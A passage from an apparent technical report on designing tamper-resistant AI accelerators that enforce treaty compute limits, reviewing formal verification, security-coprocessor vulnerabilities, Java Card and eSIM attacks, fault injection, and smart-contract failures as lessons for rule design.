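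But someone still has to read what the proof establishes. For the xv6 theorem about console output, that means about 4,600 lines of definitions plus a hardware model of about 21,000 lines. This is far less than 1.6 million lines, but too much for a treaty delegation to check over a weekend. The specification also grows as a language gains features. When Cedar added dates and durations with 15 functions, formalising them took 26 person-days, partly because the written proposal was ambiguous. Extending Torlak's translator to cover them then took eight more days and 2,537 lines. A simpler feature took three days to formalise and a few minutes to add to the translator. AI can shorten the proofs, but it can't decide what an ambiguous clause was supposed to mean, and rival governments would have to negotiate each ambiguity.

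With general bytecode, the signers also need a specification for each rule program. The specification for the cap on training runs is one line. For a program that recognises a banned kind of workload, nobody has a mathematical definition of the workload to prove the program against. Engineers could prove that the program finishes and stays within its own memory, which would protect the chip's owner, but not that it stops the right jobs. Proof therefore helps most with small decision languages, where a few months of work could remove most of the risk in the evaluator. It helps least with the measuring programs that are the main reason to want general code on the chip.

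## Choosing the processor that runs the rules: the record of security coprocessors

An evaluator that has been proved correct still has to run on a processor, alongside whatever other code runs there. If that code has a bug that lets an attacker rewrite memory, the attacker can overwrite the evaluator's decision despite the proof. Designers can run the evaluator on a processor that the accelerator or its server already contains, which could save years, or they can add a new processor that does little else.

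### Four places to put the evaluator

Petrie and Aarne set out the main candidates.

| Processor | What it can observe | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's GPU System Processor, on the GPU itself | Everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers | Starts the GPU, manages its resources, carries out the driver's commands |
| Network card | Traffic to other servers; GPU memory, through direct reads | Moves and encrypts up to 800 gigabits a second |
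| Board management module | Power use and the state of the board; possibly GPU memory | Restarts, monitors and updates the server remotely |
| Dedicated guarantee processor | Whatever the designers connect it to; in the interlock design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator | Encryption of that data |

The GPU System Processor (GSP) is probably the quickest option, because Nvidia already ships its firmware with the GPU driver, but a rule evaluator there would share the processor with a lot of other software. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100's *confidential computing* mode, which hides a customer's data from whoever operates the server. They decoded 1,588 types of command between the driver and the GSP. The mode encrypts the contents of these commands but leaves their queue markers exposed, so a hostile operator may be able to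 repeat, reorder or drop commands. A licence sent this way would therefore need its own serial number. Nvidia distributes the GSP's firmware in files of tens of megabytes and doesn't publish the source code, so rival governments could not inspect the software running alongside their rules.

A network card is easier to replace, and Amazon already fits its own cards in some Nvidia racks. The card can monitor traffic between servers but not traffic over NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs in the same server or rack. An H100 can move about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, compared with 128 over the route to the wider network. A rack of 72 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the 10^24-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty after about 160 days, and its GPUs could communicate with each other entirely over NVLink.

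The board management module plugs in and is easy to swap, but it is off the main data path, so an attacker can feed it false readings more easily.

A dedicated processor can sit on every path, but encrypting the traffic adds computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11%, which is a reason to put the accelerator and its memory inside the same security boundary.

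### Failures in processors built for security

Intel's Management Engine is the best-known precedent. It is a small processor in the chipset, which connects the main processor to other devices, and it can run while the computer is switched off. Intel has used it for remote management, anti-theft locks and feature licensing. It has access to almost all the data on the computer, according to eWeek's *Intel Issues Critical Firmware Update for Management Engine Flaws*.

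In May 2017, Intel announced a critical flaw in its remote-management feature (Intel, 2017). The login code compared only as much of the password response as the sender chose to supply, so someone without the password could log in over the network. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, this one is on the official list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

That November, Intel disclosed eight more flaws. Outside researchers had found the first. Five of the eight were buffer overflows, and the other three let a process read privileged content in ways Intel did not explain. An attacker could run code hidden from the user and the operating system. The attacker could also impersonate the engine, which undermined the attestations that depended on it.

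*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) reports that AMD's equivalent, the AMD Secure Processor, starts the machine and loads other firmware. It also runs the firmware for SEV, AMD's confidential computing system, which encrypts a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company can't read it. AMD (2026) disclosed 20 flaws in its server chips in February, 11 of which needed changes to the SEV firmware. In six of the 11, the code failed to check or enforce who could do what, and one of these flaws let an administrator go back to older firmware. The other five included mistakes in start-up, clean-up and error handling.

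Three months later, AMD disclosed that it had left some registers elsewhere on the chip unlocked, which could let an administrator run his own code on the secure processor. In August, TechSpot reported that AMD had inherited a memory error from the reference code for the *trusted platform module*, a standard component that stores keys.

AMD made a serious cryptographic mistake in the signature check on *microcode*, the low-level instructions that control how the main processor cores work. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes the Google researchers who found it. A signature covers only a hash of a file, so the check is secure only if nobody can make two files with the same hash. AMD computed the hash with CMAC, a function that doesn't guarantee this against someone who knows its key. Every chip had to contain the key, so extracting it from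 one chip was enough to attack all the others. The key was also an example printed in a US government standard, and AMD used it in several generations of chips.

According to AMD, an administrator could load forged microcode and break SEV's protection. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix 83 days later. AMD set a target of April 2025 for fixing its newest server chips.

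Management controllers have been vulnerable too. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes a flaw in Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper boards that let an administrator of the server's controller take over Nvidia's own management controller. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025) attributes the flaw to unsafe debug access.

Supermicro's server controllers had a flaw in how they checked new firmware. Each firmware file contains a table of the regions that its signature covers, and the controllers used this table without verifying that it was genuine. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Ivanov (2025), a researcher at Binarly, bypassed it and found that a related flaw could also defeat the controller's hardware root of trust. He then bypassed the second round of fixes. Ivanov (2026) confirmed in *Have you patched?* that the third round, in January 2026,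 finally tied the table to the signature. On one model, however, the new check runs in the controller's ordinary operating system, so an attacker with full control of that system might be able to bypass it.

### Boot code that nobody can change

The first code a chip runs is usually in a *boot ROM*, memory whose contents are permanently fixed at the factory. This code is a good starting point for secure boot because an attacker can't replace it, but the manufacturer also can't correct any mistakes in it.

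In April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. In recovery mode, the ROM copied data from a USB request without properly limiting the length, so anyone with a cable could run unsigned code. Nintendo could fix this only in consoles it had not yet sold.

Apple had a similar problem in 2019, when a researcher published a memory error in the USB code of its boot ROMs. It affected every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the iPhone X (2017). An attacker had to plug in a cable and repeat the attack after each restart. Apple keeps users' most important keys on a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, so this flaw alone did not reveal them. But in 2020 other researchers reported a flaw in the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM on several of the same chips.

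Both manufacturers had put USB code in the ROM to rescue devices with damaged firmware. A governed chip needs a rescue path too, but its owner controls what is sent through it. The ROM should therefore read only a record of fixed size and leave everything more complicated to code that the manufacturer can update.

### How many failures came from programmability?

| Case | Main cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
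| Intel remote management, 2017 | Feature unnecessary for security, with a faulty login check | Update, for a flaw about seven years old |
| Nvidia board controller, 2025 | Debug access left open | Update |
| Intel Management Engine, 2017 | Mostly memory errors | Update, but none planned for the oldest versions |
| AMD trusted platform module, 2026 | Memory error in borrowed code | Update, months after corrected code was available |
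| Supermicro controllers, 2025–2026 | Signature check that relied on unverified data | Three rounds over a year |
| Tegra boot ROM, 2018 | Missing length check | None for chips already sold |
| Apple boot ROM, 2019 | Memory error | None for chips already sold |
| AMD SEV firmware, February 2026 | Mostly missing permission checks | Updates, some of them ten months before disclosure |
| AMD registers, May 2026 | Missing locks | Updates, about five months before disclosure |
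| AMD microcode check, 2025 | Wrong cryptographic function | 83 days for the first fix |

Two of the ten cases involved features that a rule evaluator wouldn't need. In five others, trusted code mishandled memory or the data it was reading, and in two of those the code was permanent. Two more came from missing permissions or locks, and the last involved cryptography.

None of the published accounts attributes a flaw to a rule language or a program checker. This is weak evidence about the danger of programmability, though, because most of these processors ran only code signed by their makers, and outsiders had no program checker to attack. The Management Engine can load small applications, and Intel didn't specify in its notice whether any of the three unexplained flaws involved them. As with boot parsers, nobody counts the coprocessors without known flaws. The eBPF verifier is still the best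 evidence of what a program checker adds.

The cases show that a fixed set of commands can have serious flaws, as the SEV firmware did. Two of the ten flaws were in the code that decides whether to accept an update. Any chip with replaceable rules needs such code, even if each rule is a single number.

### Smaller and open designs

OpenTitan is a security chip whose circuit design and firmware are both open source. Google launched the project in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, runs it. The first full design has a 32-kilobyte boot ROM and two copies of a small processor core that run the same code, so the chip can raise an alarm if their results differ.

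Caliptra, a block inside data-centre chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, checks and measures firmware at start-up and signs attestations. Its first version has a 48-kilobyte ROM and room for 128 kilobytes of code that the manufacturer can update, so all its code is less than a hundredth the size of the GSP's firmware. The firmware is in Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors in the table.

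The security firm NCC Group reviewed a pre-release version of Caliptra in 2023 and published its report. In 2025 researchers showed that a physical attack, measuring power consumption, could reveal secret values in Caliptra's circuit for a newer type of signature. Determined attackers haven't had long to work on either design, so a short list of known flaws doesn't prove much yet. The designs' small size and openness are better reasons for confidence.

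Neither would be a complete guarantee processor, because they start a chip safely and attest to its firmware but don't monitor what the accelerator computes. They could hold the keys for an evaluator that runs elsewhere.

### Keeping the keys away from the evaluator

A designer can divide the trusted code into compartments so that a bug in one gives an attacker little control over the others. One compartment would hold only the evaluator, another would hold a key store that signs attestations but never releases a key, and a third would hold the update logic, which installs new policies and firmware.

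An attacker who takes over the evaluator can make it approve everything, so the rule fails on that chip and on every other chip he can reach with the same bug. Separating the evaluator from the keys and the update mechanism can't prevent this, but it does stop him from copying the chip's key to a computer that then poses as the chip, and from disabling the updates that would repair the bug. If the keys were in the evaluator's memory, an update would not be enough, because the signers would also have to stop trusting every key that might have leaked.

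The boundary helps only if secrets stay behind it. On the AMD processor that *Insecure Until Proven Updated* analysed, the secure processor's operating system read a 32-byte secret from the chip's fuses and returned it to the SEV firmware on request. A bug in the SEV firmware could therefore expose the secret. A safer interface would accept a request to sign something and return only the signature.

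The key store must also limit what it signs, because an attacker who controls the evaluator could ask it to sign a false statement. It should add the firmware version and the policy's hash itself, from its own measurements.

Moreira-Sanchez, Ryan and Garcia (2022), in *Protocols for a two-tiered trusted computing base*, designed a system along these lines. A small, separate processor, partly inspired by OpenTitan, holds the long-term keys and handles secure boot and attestation, while a larger trusted layer on the main processor handles more complex services. The small processor re-measures the larger layer's code as it runs and forces a restart if the code has changed. They used an automatic tool to verify the protocols between the small processor and the larger layer. The measurements cover only code, so they could miss an attack that changed only the evaluator's data, such as a stored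 limit.

The hardware can enforce the boundaries too. Asmussen and Weinhold's *An Architecture for Shrinking the TCB of TEEs on Heterogeneous Systems* proposes placing a small circuit beside each processor to control what memory and other processors that processor can reach. The root of trust starts first, then sets up and locks its own circuit before handing the rest of the chip to the operating system's kernel. From then on, the kernel can deny service but can't read the root of trust's secrets. An owner could still use denial of service to escape a rule that fails open.

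### Does a dedicated processor shrink the trusted computing base?

Moving the evaluator off the GSP removes the GSP's firmware from the trusted computing base only if the new processor can obtain its inputs and enforce its decisions without relying on that firmware.

Enforcement is the easier half. An interlock can stop passing data, and the accelerator can't prevent it. The accelerator might go on computing with what it already holds in memory, but the results could not leave. The inputs vary from rule to rule:

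| Rule | Where a dedicated processor gets the input | Is the accelerator's firmware still trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence expiry | Its own clock | No |
| Communication partners | Traffic through the interlock | No, if the interlock covers every link |
| Evaluation before deployment | Hash of the weights as they pass through the interlock | No |
| Usage cap | The accelerator's performance counters | Yes |
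| Training-compute cap | Declared operations, with a sample recomputed | Partly, because the processor must read the accelerator's memory |

For the first three rules, the new processor replaces tens of megabytes of closed firmware with something outsiders can audit. The usage cap still depends on the accelerator's firmware, because even a correct evaluator would accept a false count from it. For that rule, the trusted computing base keeps everything it had before and adds the second processor, its firmware and its supply chain.

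The training-compute cap is in between because a memory read can return the wrong data. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake reads that pass through several components on their way to an external processor. A processor inside the chip can also have this problem. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD's secure processor could read out-of-date data from memory because the host controlled a setting for how the secure processor shared data with the main processor's caches.

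GPUs also keep *page tables*, which record where each program's data is in memory. In 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto corrupted these tables by flipping bits in the memory chips. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains that an ordinary GPU program could then read and write any of the GPU's memory. The researchers demonstrated the attack on GDDR6, a type of memory that the leading AI accelerators don't use. But an attacker with the same access could alter the data a guarantee processor was about to check, and improving the evaluator wouldn't prevent that.

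For the usage cap, designers would therefore gain more from a hardware counter in the accelerator that its firmware could not change than from a smaller evaluator. The guarantee processor could read that counter directly, so its trusted computing base would include one more simple circuit instead of all the accelerator's firmware.

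## Resisting an owner who holds the chip: lessons from smart cards

Even if firmware can't change a hardware counter, the chip's owner still has physical access to it. Makers of smart cards, the small computers in bank cards, SIM cards and pay-TV decoders, have faced hostile owners for decades. Many cards also accept new programs after they are sold, which makes them the closest existing analogue to a chip that accepts rule programs.

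### Java Card and the check that most cards leave out

*Java Card* is a cut-down version of the Java programming language for smart cards. Its owner, Oracle, says nearly six billion devices a year use it, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle, Gemalto Downplay Java Card Vulnerabilities*. Programs called *applets* reach the card as bytecode, which a small virtual machine on the card runs. One card can hold applets from several companies.

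*Bytecode verification on Java smart cards* (Leroy, 2002) lists three protections that Java uses against untrusted programs. First, the virtual machine handles data through *references* instead of memory addresses. A reference is a token that names one object, and a program can copy a reference but can't make one up. Second, programs can reach the hardware only through approved routines. Third, a checker confirms before a program runs that it never uses a number where a reference belongs.

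Java Card keeps the first two and adds a *firewall* between applets. *Java Card security, Software and Combined attacks* (Dubreuil, 2016) explains that each object belongs to the package of applets that created it. The virtual machine refuses access from any other package unless the object's owner has deliberately shared it. The card's system software can access every object.

Most cards left out the third protection because they had too little memory. The standard checking method records the type of every stored value at each point the program can jump to. For a moderately complex routine with 50 such points, that takes just over three kilobytes, but a typical card in 2001 had only one or two kilobytes of working memory. Card issuers therefore checked applets on an ordinary computer and signed the ones that passed. Leroy objected that this added the off-card tools to the trusted computing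 base, and that nobody had settled who was liable if those tools approved a bad applet.

Leroy showed that the check could fit on a card by restricting the programs it had to accept, whereas Linux's developers made their checker more elaborate so that it would accept more programs. An applet must have an empty working stack whenever it jumps, and each storage slot must hold the same type of value throughout a routine. Software off the card rewrites ordinary applets to fit these restrictions, which made Leroy's test applets 0.1% smaller. Nobody has to trust that software, because the card would reject a bad rewrite. The check needs roughly 100 bytes of working memory, and a version in hand-written assembly took up 4.5 kilobytes. The check would take about a second per kilobyte of applet on a typical card processor of the time.

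Off-card checking worked tolerably while a single bank or phone company controlled each card and had good reason to protect it. Welte (2025), in *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard*, argues that it stopped working with the *eSIM*, a chip that stores mobile subscriptions as downloadable *profiles*. Profiles can contain applets, and each operator can load applets into its own profile on a chip it shares with competitors. The card's security then depends on every operator in the world running the check honestly, and on governments not pressuring operators to do otherwise. A chip that accepts rule programs signed by rival governments would have the same problem.

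### Treating a number as a reference

The typical logical attack on a Java Card is *type confusion*, in which the virtual machine treats data of one type as another. If it accepts a number as a reference, the program can choose which part of memory to read by choosing the number. A program can also exploit confusion between two kinds of object. On some cards, an array stores its length where an ordinary object stores its first field. A program that gets the card to treat an array as an ordinary object can overwrite the length by writing to that field, then read far past the array's end, into other applets' keys.

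An attacker can create the confusion by editing the bytecode after compilation, which a program checker would catch, or by exploiting a flaw in the virtual machine with an applet that passes the check. Dubreuil, who worked at a laboratory that evaluates cards, found several such flaws. One virtual machine read certain jump distances as positive numbers when the specification allowed negative ones, so the card ran code at a different location from the one the checker had inspected. Another flaw let an applet write two bytes past the end of its stack. Dubreuil extended this attack until the applet could change its own security context, and the firewall then let it read every object on the card.

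The checker can be wrong too. Lancia and Bouffard's *Java Card Virtual Machine Compromising from a Bytecode Verified Applet* disclosed a flaw in Oracle's checker that let an approved applet run machine code and copy the card's memory. Dubreuil considers such flaws the most powerful because in theory they work on every maker's cards, whereas a flaw in one virtual machine usually doesn't carry over to others.

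### The 2019 warning and the Kigen eSIM

In March 2019 Security Explorations, a Polish research company, reported flaws in the latest version of Java Card. The company said it had confirmed 18 of them in Oracle's software, and the total soon reached 34. Most were missing type and memory checks in the virtual machine. The company used one of the flaws to take over SIM cards made by Gemalto.

Oracle replied that the flaws were in its reference implementation, a model version not meant for real products, and that its off-card checker would catch malicious applets. Security Explorations answered that an attacker can skip a check that runs off the card. Gemalto did not consider the first flaw specific to its cards a vulnerability, because an attacker would have to load a malicious applet first. Security Explorations then reported another flaw that let anyone load applets onto certain Gemalto SIM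 cards by text message, without authentication.

In 2025 the same researchers broke an eSIM chip running software from Kigen, a British company. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes how they installed an applet using keys that the industry had published for a standard test profile, then exploited type confusion between arrays and objects, as in 2019. They extracted the private key that proves the chip's identity and used it to download unencrypted profiles they had bought from operators including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. They also copied one of their own subscriptions onto a second phone, which then received the first phone's calls and messages.

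The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, blamed the published keys. Its *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025) tells operators to keep such keys confidential and to make sure every applet passes a bytecode check. Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025) also attributes the problem mainly to the test profile, and says an attacker would need physical access to the chip. Kigen's update strengthens the virtual machine. It also blocks applets on test profiles because there was "currently no reliable method to enforce bytecode verification".

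Security Explorations considers the virtual machine the real cause, and a test on another maker's chip supports this view. Its researchers used the same published keys to load an applet onto an eSIM chip from Giesecke+Devrient. That chip also allowed type confusion, but it stored array lengths where the applet couldn't reach them, so the attack written for Kigen's chip would not have worked. The researchers did not say whether a new attack could succeed. Changing the test keys also doesn't stop a hostile operator, because each operator chooses the keys for its own profiles.

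Kigen had tried to add type checks before the attack. According to Security Explorations, the checks covered almost all of Java Card's roughly 180 instructions but looked only at the top item on the stack and didn't follow the program through its jumps. The researchers counted more than 100 places where the checks failed. Kigen said it had written its virtual machine from scratch and its team had not known about the 2019 findings.

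### Faults that change a program after its check

Even a flawless virtual machine can make mistakes if the chip's owner disturbs the hardware. In a *fault attack*, a brief disturbance makes the processor skip a step or read a wrong value. Bouffard (2014), in *A Generic Approach for Protecting Java Card Smart Card Against Software Attacks*, describes the main kinds, which use voltage spikes, irregular clock signals, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. A smart card is especially exposed because it gets its power and clock signal from the reader, which may belong to the attacker.

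Until about 2010, researchers mostly used faults to extract cryptographic keys, and attacked applets separately with software. Barbu, Thiebeauld and Guerin (2010) combined the two in *Attacks on Java Card 3.0 Combining Fault and Logical Attacks*. Their applet passed the bytecode check, which the version of Java Card they used requires to happen on the card. Some types are known only while a program runs, so the card has to check them then. A laser pulse stopped the card from enforcing one of these checks, and the applet obtained the type confusion that the bytecode check was supposed to prevent. In a second demonstration, they could turn any routine already on the card into malicious code.

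Dubreuil later tested a similar *combined attack* on five products from four manufacturers. The attack uses a fault to divert a checked program into hidden code. Each product made more than ten illegal jumps in fewer than 40,000 attempts. The table shows how often the fault worked once he had found the best position and moment for it.

| Product | Random variation in timing | Success rate once tuned | Full attack succeeded |
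|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Yes | Under 1% | Yes |
| A3 | Yes | Under 1% | Yes |
| B3 | No | About 97% | Yes |
| C2 | No | About 2% | No |
| D2 | No | About 8% | No |

Random timing made the attack harder to repeat, but both products that had it still fell.

The owner of a governed chip could inject a fault at the last step of any rule, where the chip acts on the decision. This attack threatens a plain licence counter as much as a bytecode engine, but expressive formats give the owner more targets. Each instruction type has its own code for fetching and checking values, and a fault in any of that code may help the attack. Java Card has about 180 instructions to protect, while most of the ten test rules need only four operations.

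The effects of a fault can also last longer. In another of Dubreuil's attacks, one successful fault left the applet with a forged reference that it could use indefinitely. A fault against a licence counter gives the owner a shorter-lived advantage if the chip repeats its check often, because he would have to repeat the fault too.

A fault attack is also much more likely to succeed if the attacker writes the program himself. Dubreuil calculated that a fault corrupting an ordinary jump would reach one chosen destination about once in 256 times, compared with 255 times in 256 in an applet designed for the purpose. Owners of governed chips couldn't normally load such a program without the signers' approval. However, a government that signs the rules and also owns thousands of the chips could propose one, and its laboratories could test the fault in private. The other signers would have to notice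 that a harmless-looking program was unusually easy to corrupt. Dubreuil suggests screening applets for odd features, such as an object with 254 identical fields, and sending suspicious ones to a human reviewer. A decision language without jumps or references would leave an attacker far fewer ways to build such a program.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to make each important decision more than once. Dubreuil's results imply a success rate of at least one in 4,000 while the attacker is still searching, or about one success an hour at one attempt a second. If he needed two independent successes, the odds would be one in 16 million and the average wait about six months. But two checks in a fixed sequence are not independent once the attacker has found the right moment to inject the fault. On product B3, a fault that works 97% of the time would get past both checks about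 94% of the time if he could repeat it with the same precision. The checks therefore need to use different code or circuits and run at unpredictable intervals, and each one takes time.

*Redundant encoding* protects stored values. If a chip stores "allowed" as 1 and "refused" as 0, one flipped bit reverses the decision. The chip can instead use two long patterns that differ in many places and treat any other value as an attack. This uses more memory and requires extra comparisons. Many cards also encrypt their memory, so that a fault produces a random value instead of one the attacker chose.

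A virtual machine can also record the type of every value and check it at each instruction. Leroy considered this too slow for cards and thought it used too much memory. He noted that special hardware could speed up some of the checks but wouldn't save any memory. Protecting only the working stack takes fewer resources. Bouffard evaluated a stack that keeps numbers and references apart, and *Java Card Operand Stack* compares several other protections mainly by how much they slow the card.

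Cards also have sensors for light, heat and voltage, which can disable the card temporarily or permanently. These sensors can raise false alarms, and they don't protect against software attacks like the one on Kigen's chip, which had tamper-resistant silicon and countermeasures against faults.

### What a certificate covers

Buyers rarely have the skill to test any of this, so they rely on *Common Criteria*, an international scheme under which a licensed laboratory examines a product against written security requirements. Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A separate rating covers how hard the product is to break, and its top grade, AVA_VAN.5, requires the laboratory to try attacks that take considerable skill and equipment.

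The examination is useful because makers can fix a flaw far more easily before they have sold the cards, and Dubreuil came across the virtual machine flaws described above during his laboratory's evaluation work. But a certificate covers only what the requirements mention. The GSMA's scheme requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, and Kigen's certified chip still had the flaws. According to Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme* (2025), when the company asked why, the GSMA replied that the flaws were "not within the scope of the initial programme". None of the GSMA's eSIM specifications required a bytecode check either, though it expected that to change.

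Higher certification levels do not rule out failures. In *How a Security Anomaly was Accidentally Found in an EAL6+ JavaCard*, Teuwen (2020) reports that one card's response time revealed the length of a PIN. In 2024 the French firm NinjaLab showed how to extract private keys from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations.

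Security certifications also expire. For eSIM chips they last five years, but the digital certificate that identifies Kigen's chip was valid for 100. A governed chip could easily outlast its evaluation too. The chip's security requirements would also have to list a malicious signer among the attackers, or the laboratory would have no reason to test the chip with hostile rule programs.

### From a three-euro card to an AI accelerator

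Leroy, in *Smart card security from a programming language and static analysis perspective*, describes a typical card with an 8-bit processor running at 5 megahertz, four kilobytes of working memory, and an average price of three euros. Most of Java Card's compromises follow from those figures. An AI accelerator could easily run an on-chip check like Leroy's, which took about 1.5 milliseconds per kilobyte on a 500-megahertz desktop processor, and could also record types while rules run.

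A large chip also has more room for redundant circuits, but this helps mainly with simple rules. To defeat the ten thousand licence counters in Petrie's design, an attacker would have to disturb thousands of circuits that check their licences at random times. Editing the circuits by hand would be difficult because their features are smaller than most ion-beam tools can resolve. A bytecode engine with 64 kilobytes of its own memory needs over three million transistors for the memory alone, so only about 130 engines would fit in the space of those counters. That may still be enough, but all 130 would run the same rule program, so a flaw in the program would affect every engine.

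The rewards are larger too. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion-dollar budget that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. At $30,000 per chip, destroying a hundred for practice would use only 0.3% of that budget. Unlocking the rest one at a time would still take a lot of work, unless breaking the first chip exposed a secret that worked on the others. Breaking Kigen's chip did expose such a secret, an identity key that was enough to download profiles from many operators' servers. Security Explorations also found a key shared by Kigen cards of different brands. Governed chips should therefore have no secrets in common, and the signers should be able to stop trusting any single chip.

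Heat makes the enclosure harder to build than a smart card's. A card maker can cover a chip with resin and sensors because the chip uses very little power. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts, and any protective layer between it and its cooler makes that heat harder to remove. At full power, a layer that added 0.01 degrees Celsius of thermal resistance per watt would make the chip seven degrees hotter. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that works with air and liquid cooling and adds little thermal resistance.

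Voltage sensors are also harder to calibrate on an accelerator than on a smart card, because an accelerator's power use rises and falls sharply. Sensors that are too sensitive could shut down the chip or trigger its self-destruct circuit during lawful work, while looser settings could let the owner inject faults. Designers could avoid part of this problem by giving the guarantee processor its own regulated power supply and clock inside the enclosure, which a smart card is too small to hold.

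## Writing rules that say what was agreed: the record of smart contracts

A chip can withstand every physical attack and run an evaluator that has been proved correct, on time, yet enforce the wrong rule because the people who wrote it made a mistake. Programmers who write *smart contracts* have been making this kind of mistake in public for ten years.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain such as Ethereum. It holds cryptocurrency and pays it out as its code directs, with no bank in between. A lending contract, for example, might return a deposit once the borrower repays the loan. Anyone can read the code, and anyone can call it for a fee. If the code lets a stranger withdraw other people's deposits, the stranger can take the money even though every computer on the network runs the program correctly.

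### Four mistaken contracts

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum and raised about $150 million in 2016. Its withdrawal code checked an investor's balance, sent the money, and only then reduced the balance. On Ethereum, sending money to a contract also runs that contract's code. In June, an attacker's contract requested the same withdrawal again before the fund had reduced the balance. By repeating this, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. Each step did what its author meant, but the steps were in the wrong order. The security firm Deja Vu had reviewed the code, and five days before the attack the developers had told investors that a newly discovered bug of this type put none of their money at risk.

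The fund's terms gave its code priority over any description in words, so somebody claiming to be the attacker could argue that he had broken no rule. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed, and in July they altered the ledger to return the money. They had time only because the fund's rules locked the withdrawn money for about four weeks.

The software company Parity offered Ethereum wallets that required signatures from several owners. Each wallet relied on one shared library contract for most of its code. Parity had released that library in July 2017 to fix a flaw that let thieves take about $30 million, but nobody had set the library's own owner. In November a user made himself its owner and triggered its self-destruct function. He gained nothing, but 587 wallets lost the code they needed to pay out, and about 514,000 ether, worth more than $150 million at the time, has been stuck ever since.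 Developers had audited an earlier version of the wallet, before Parity split it into two parts.

In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, a currency exchange on the Sui blockchain. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) traces the theft to one faulty comparison. The contract had to multiply a number by 2^64 within 256 bits, which is safe only if the number is below 2^192. A library function checked for this, but it allowed numbers up to almost 2^256. The attacker chose inputs whose product was just over 2^192, so the multiplication lost its top bits and gave a tiny result. The contract then charged the attacker a single unit of currency for a very large stake in the exchange, which the attacker cashed in.

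Cetus's developers had written the contract in Move, a language designed to prevent this type of error. Move stops a program when an addition or multiplication overflows, but not when a left shift does, and the contract used a left shift to multiply.

The audit firm OtterSec had found a very similar flaw in early 2023, in a version of the code for another blockchain, and the developers had fixed it. A few months later, they moved the code to Sui and introduced the faulty check. OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, reviewed the Sui version without finding it. A third firm, Zellic, reported nothing serious in April 2025, a month before the theft. Dedaub suggests that the auditors may not have had the library in their scope. According to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, Cetus conceded that its audits had given it a false sense of security. Sui's operators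 froze about $162 million by refusing the attacker's transactions, and critics complained that so few people had the power to do that.

Balancer, another exchange, lost $121.1 million in November 2025 because of a rounding error. Rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million of it, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, explain that the contract converted amounts at an exchange rate and always rounded down. At a rate of about 1.058, 17 million units become 17,988,250, and the rounding loses less than one unit. But 17 units become 17.99, which rounds down to 17, so the whole 5.8% increase disappears. The attacker shrank the pools' balances until they were that small, then traded at the distorted price many times in a single batch.

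Balancer's programmers had commented in the code that they expected the rounding to have a minimal effect. An earlier version of the comment added that there would be no error unless somebody overrode a particular function. In 2021 developers overrode it in new types of pool. Four firms audited Balancer's code, each with a different scope. OpenZeppelin's audits did not cover the vulnerable pools, which developers added during and just after its second review. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the firm's auditors noticed the rounding in a related pool in October 2021 but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it, so they marked it "undetermined severity". When they reviewed the vulnerable pools a year later, the mathematical library was out of scope.

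At Parity, Cetus and Balancer, developers changed or moved code after a review, which made a previously true assumption false. Signers who update a chip rule every few months would run the same risk with each update.

### Losses from code and losses from signatures

Mistakes in contract code are common, but attacks on the people and systems that sign transactions cost far more. The blockchain security company Hacken sorts losses by cause, and its figures for early 2026 appear in BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* and Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report*.

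| Period | All losses | Flaws in contract code | Largest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.0 billion | $512 million (13%) | Failures of access control, including stolen keys: $2.1 billion (53%) |
| January–March 2026 | $483 million | $86 million (18%) | Phishing and other deception: $306 million (63%) |
| April–June 2026 | $764 million | About $84 million (11%) | Compromised keys and signing systems: about $675 million (88%) |

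Contract flaws caused 72 of the 111 incidents in the first half of 2026, but only about a seventh of the losses.

The gap then grew much wider. On 29 October, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in about 20 minutes by targeting its signing system, according to *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (The Straits Times, 2026). *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) argues that nobody stole Binance's keys, because the exchange's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses that the security firm CertiK tracked that month.

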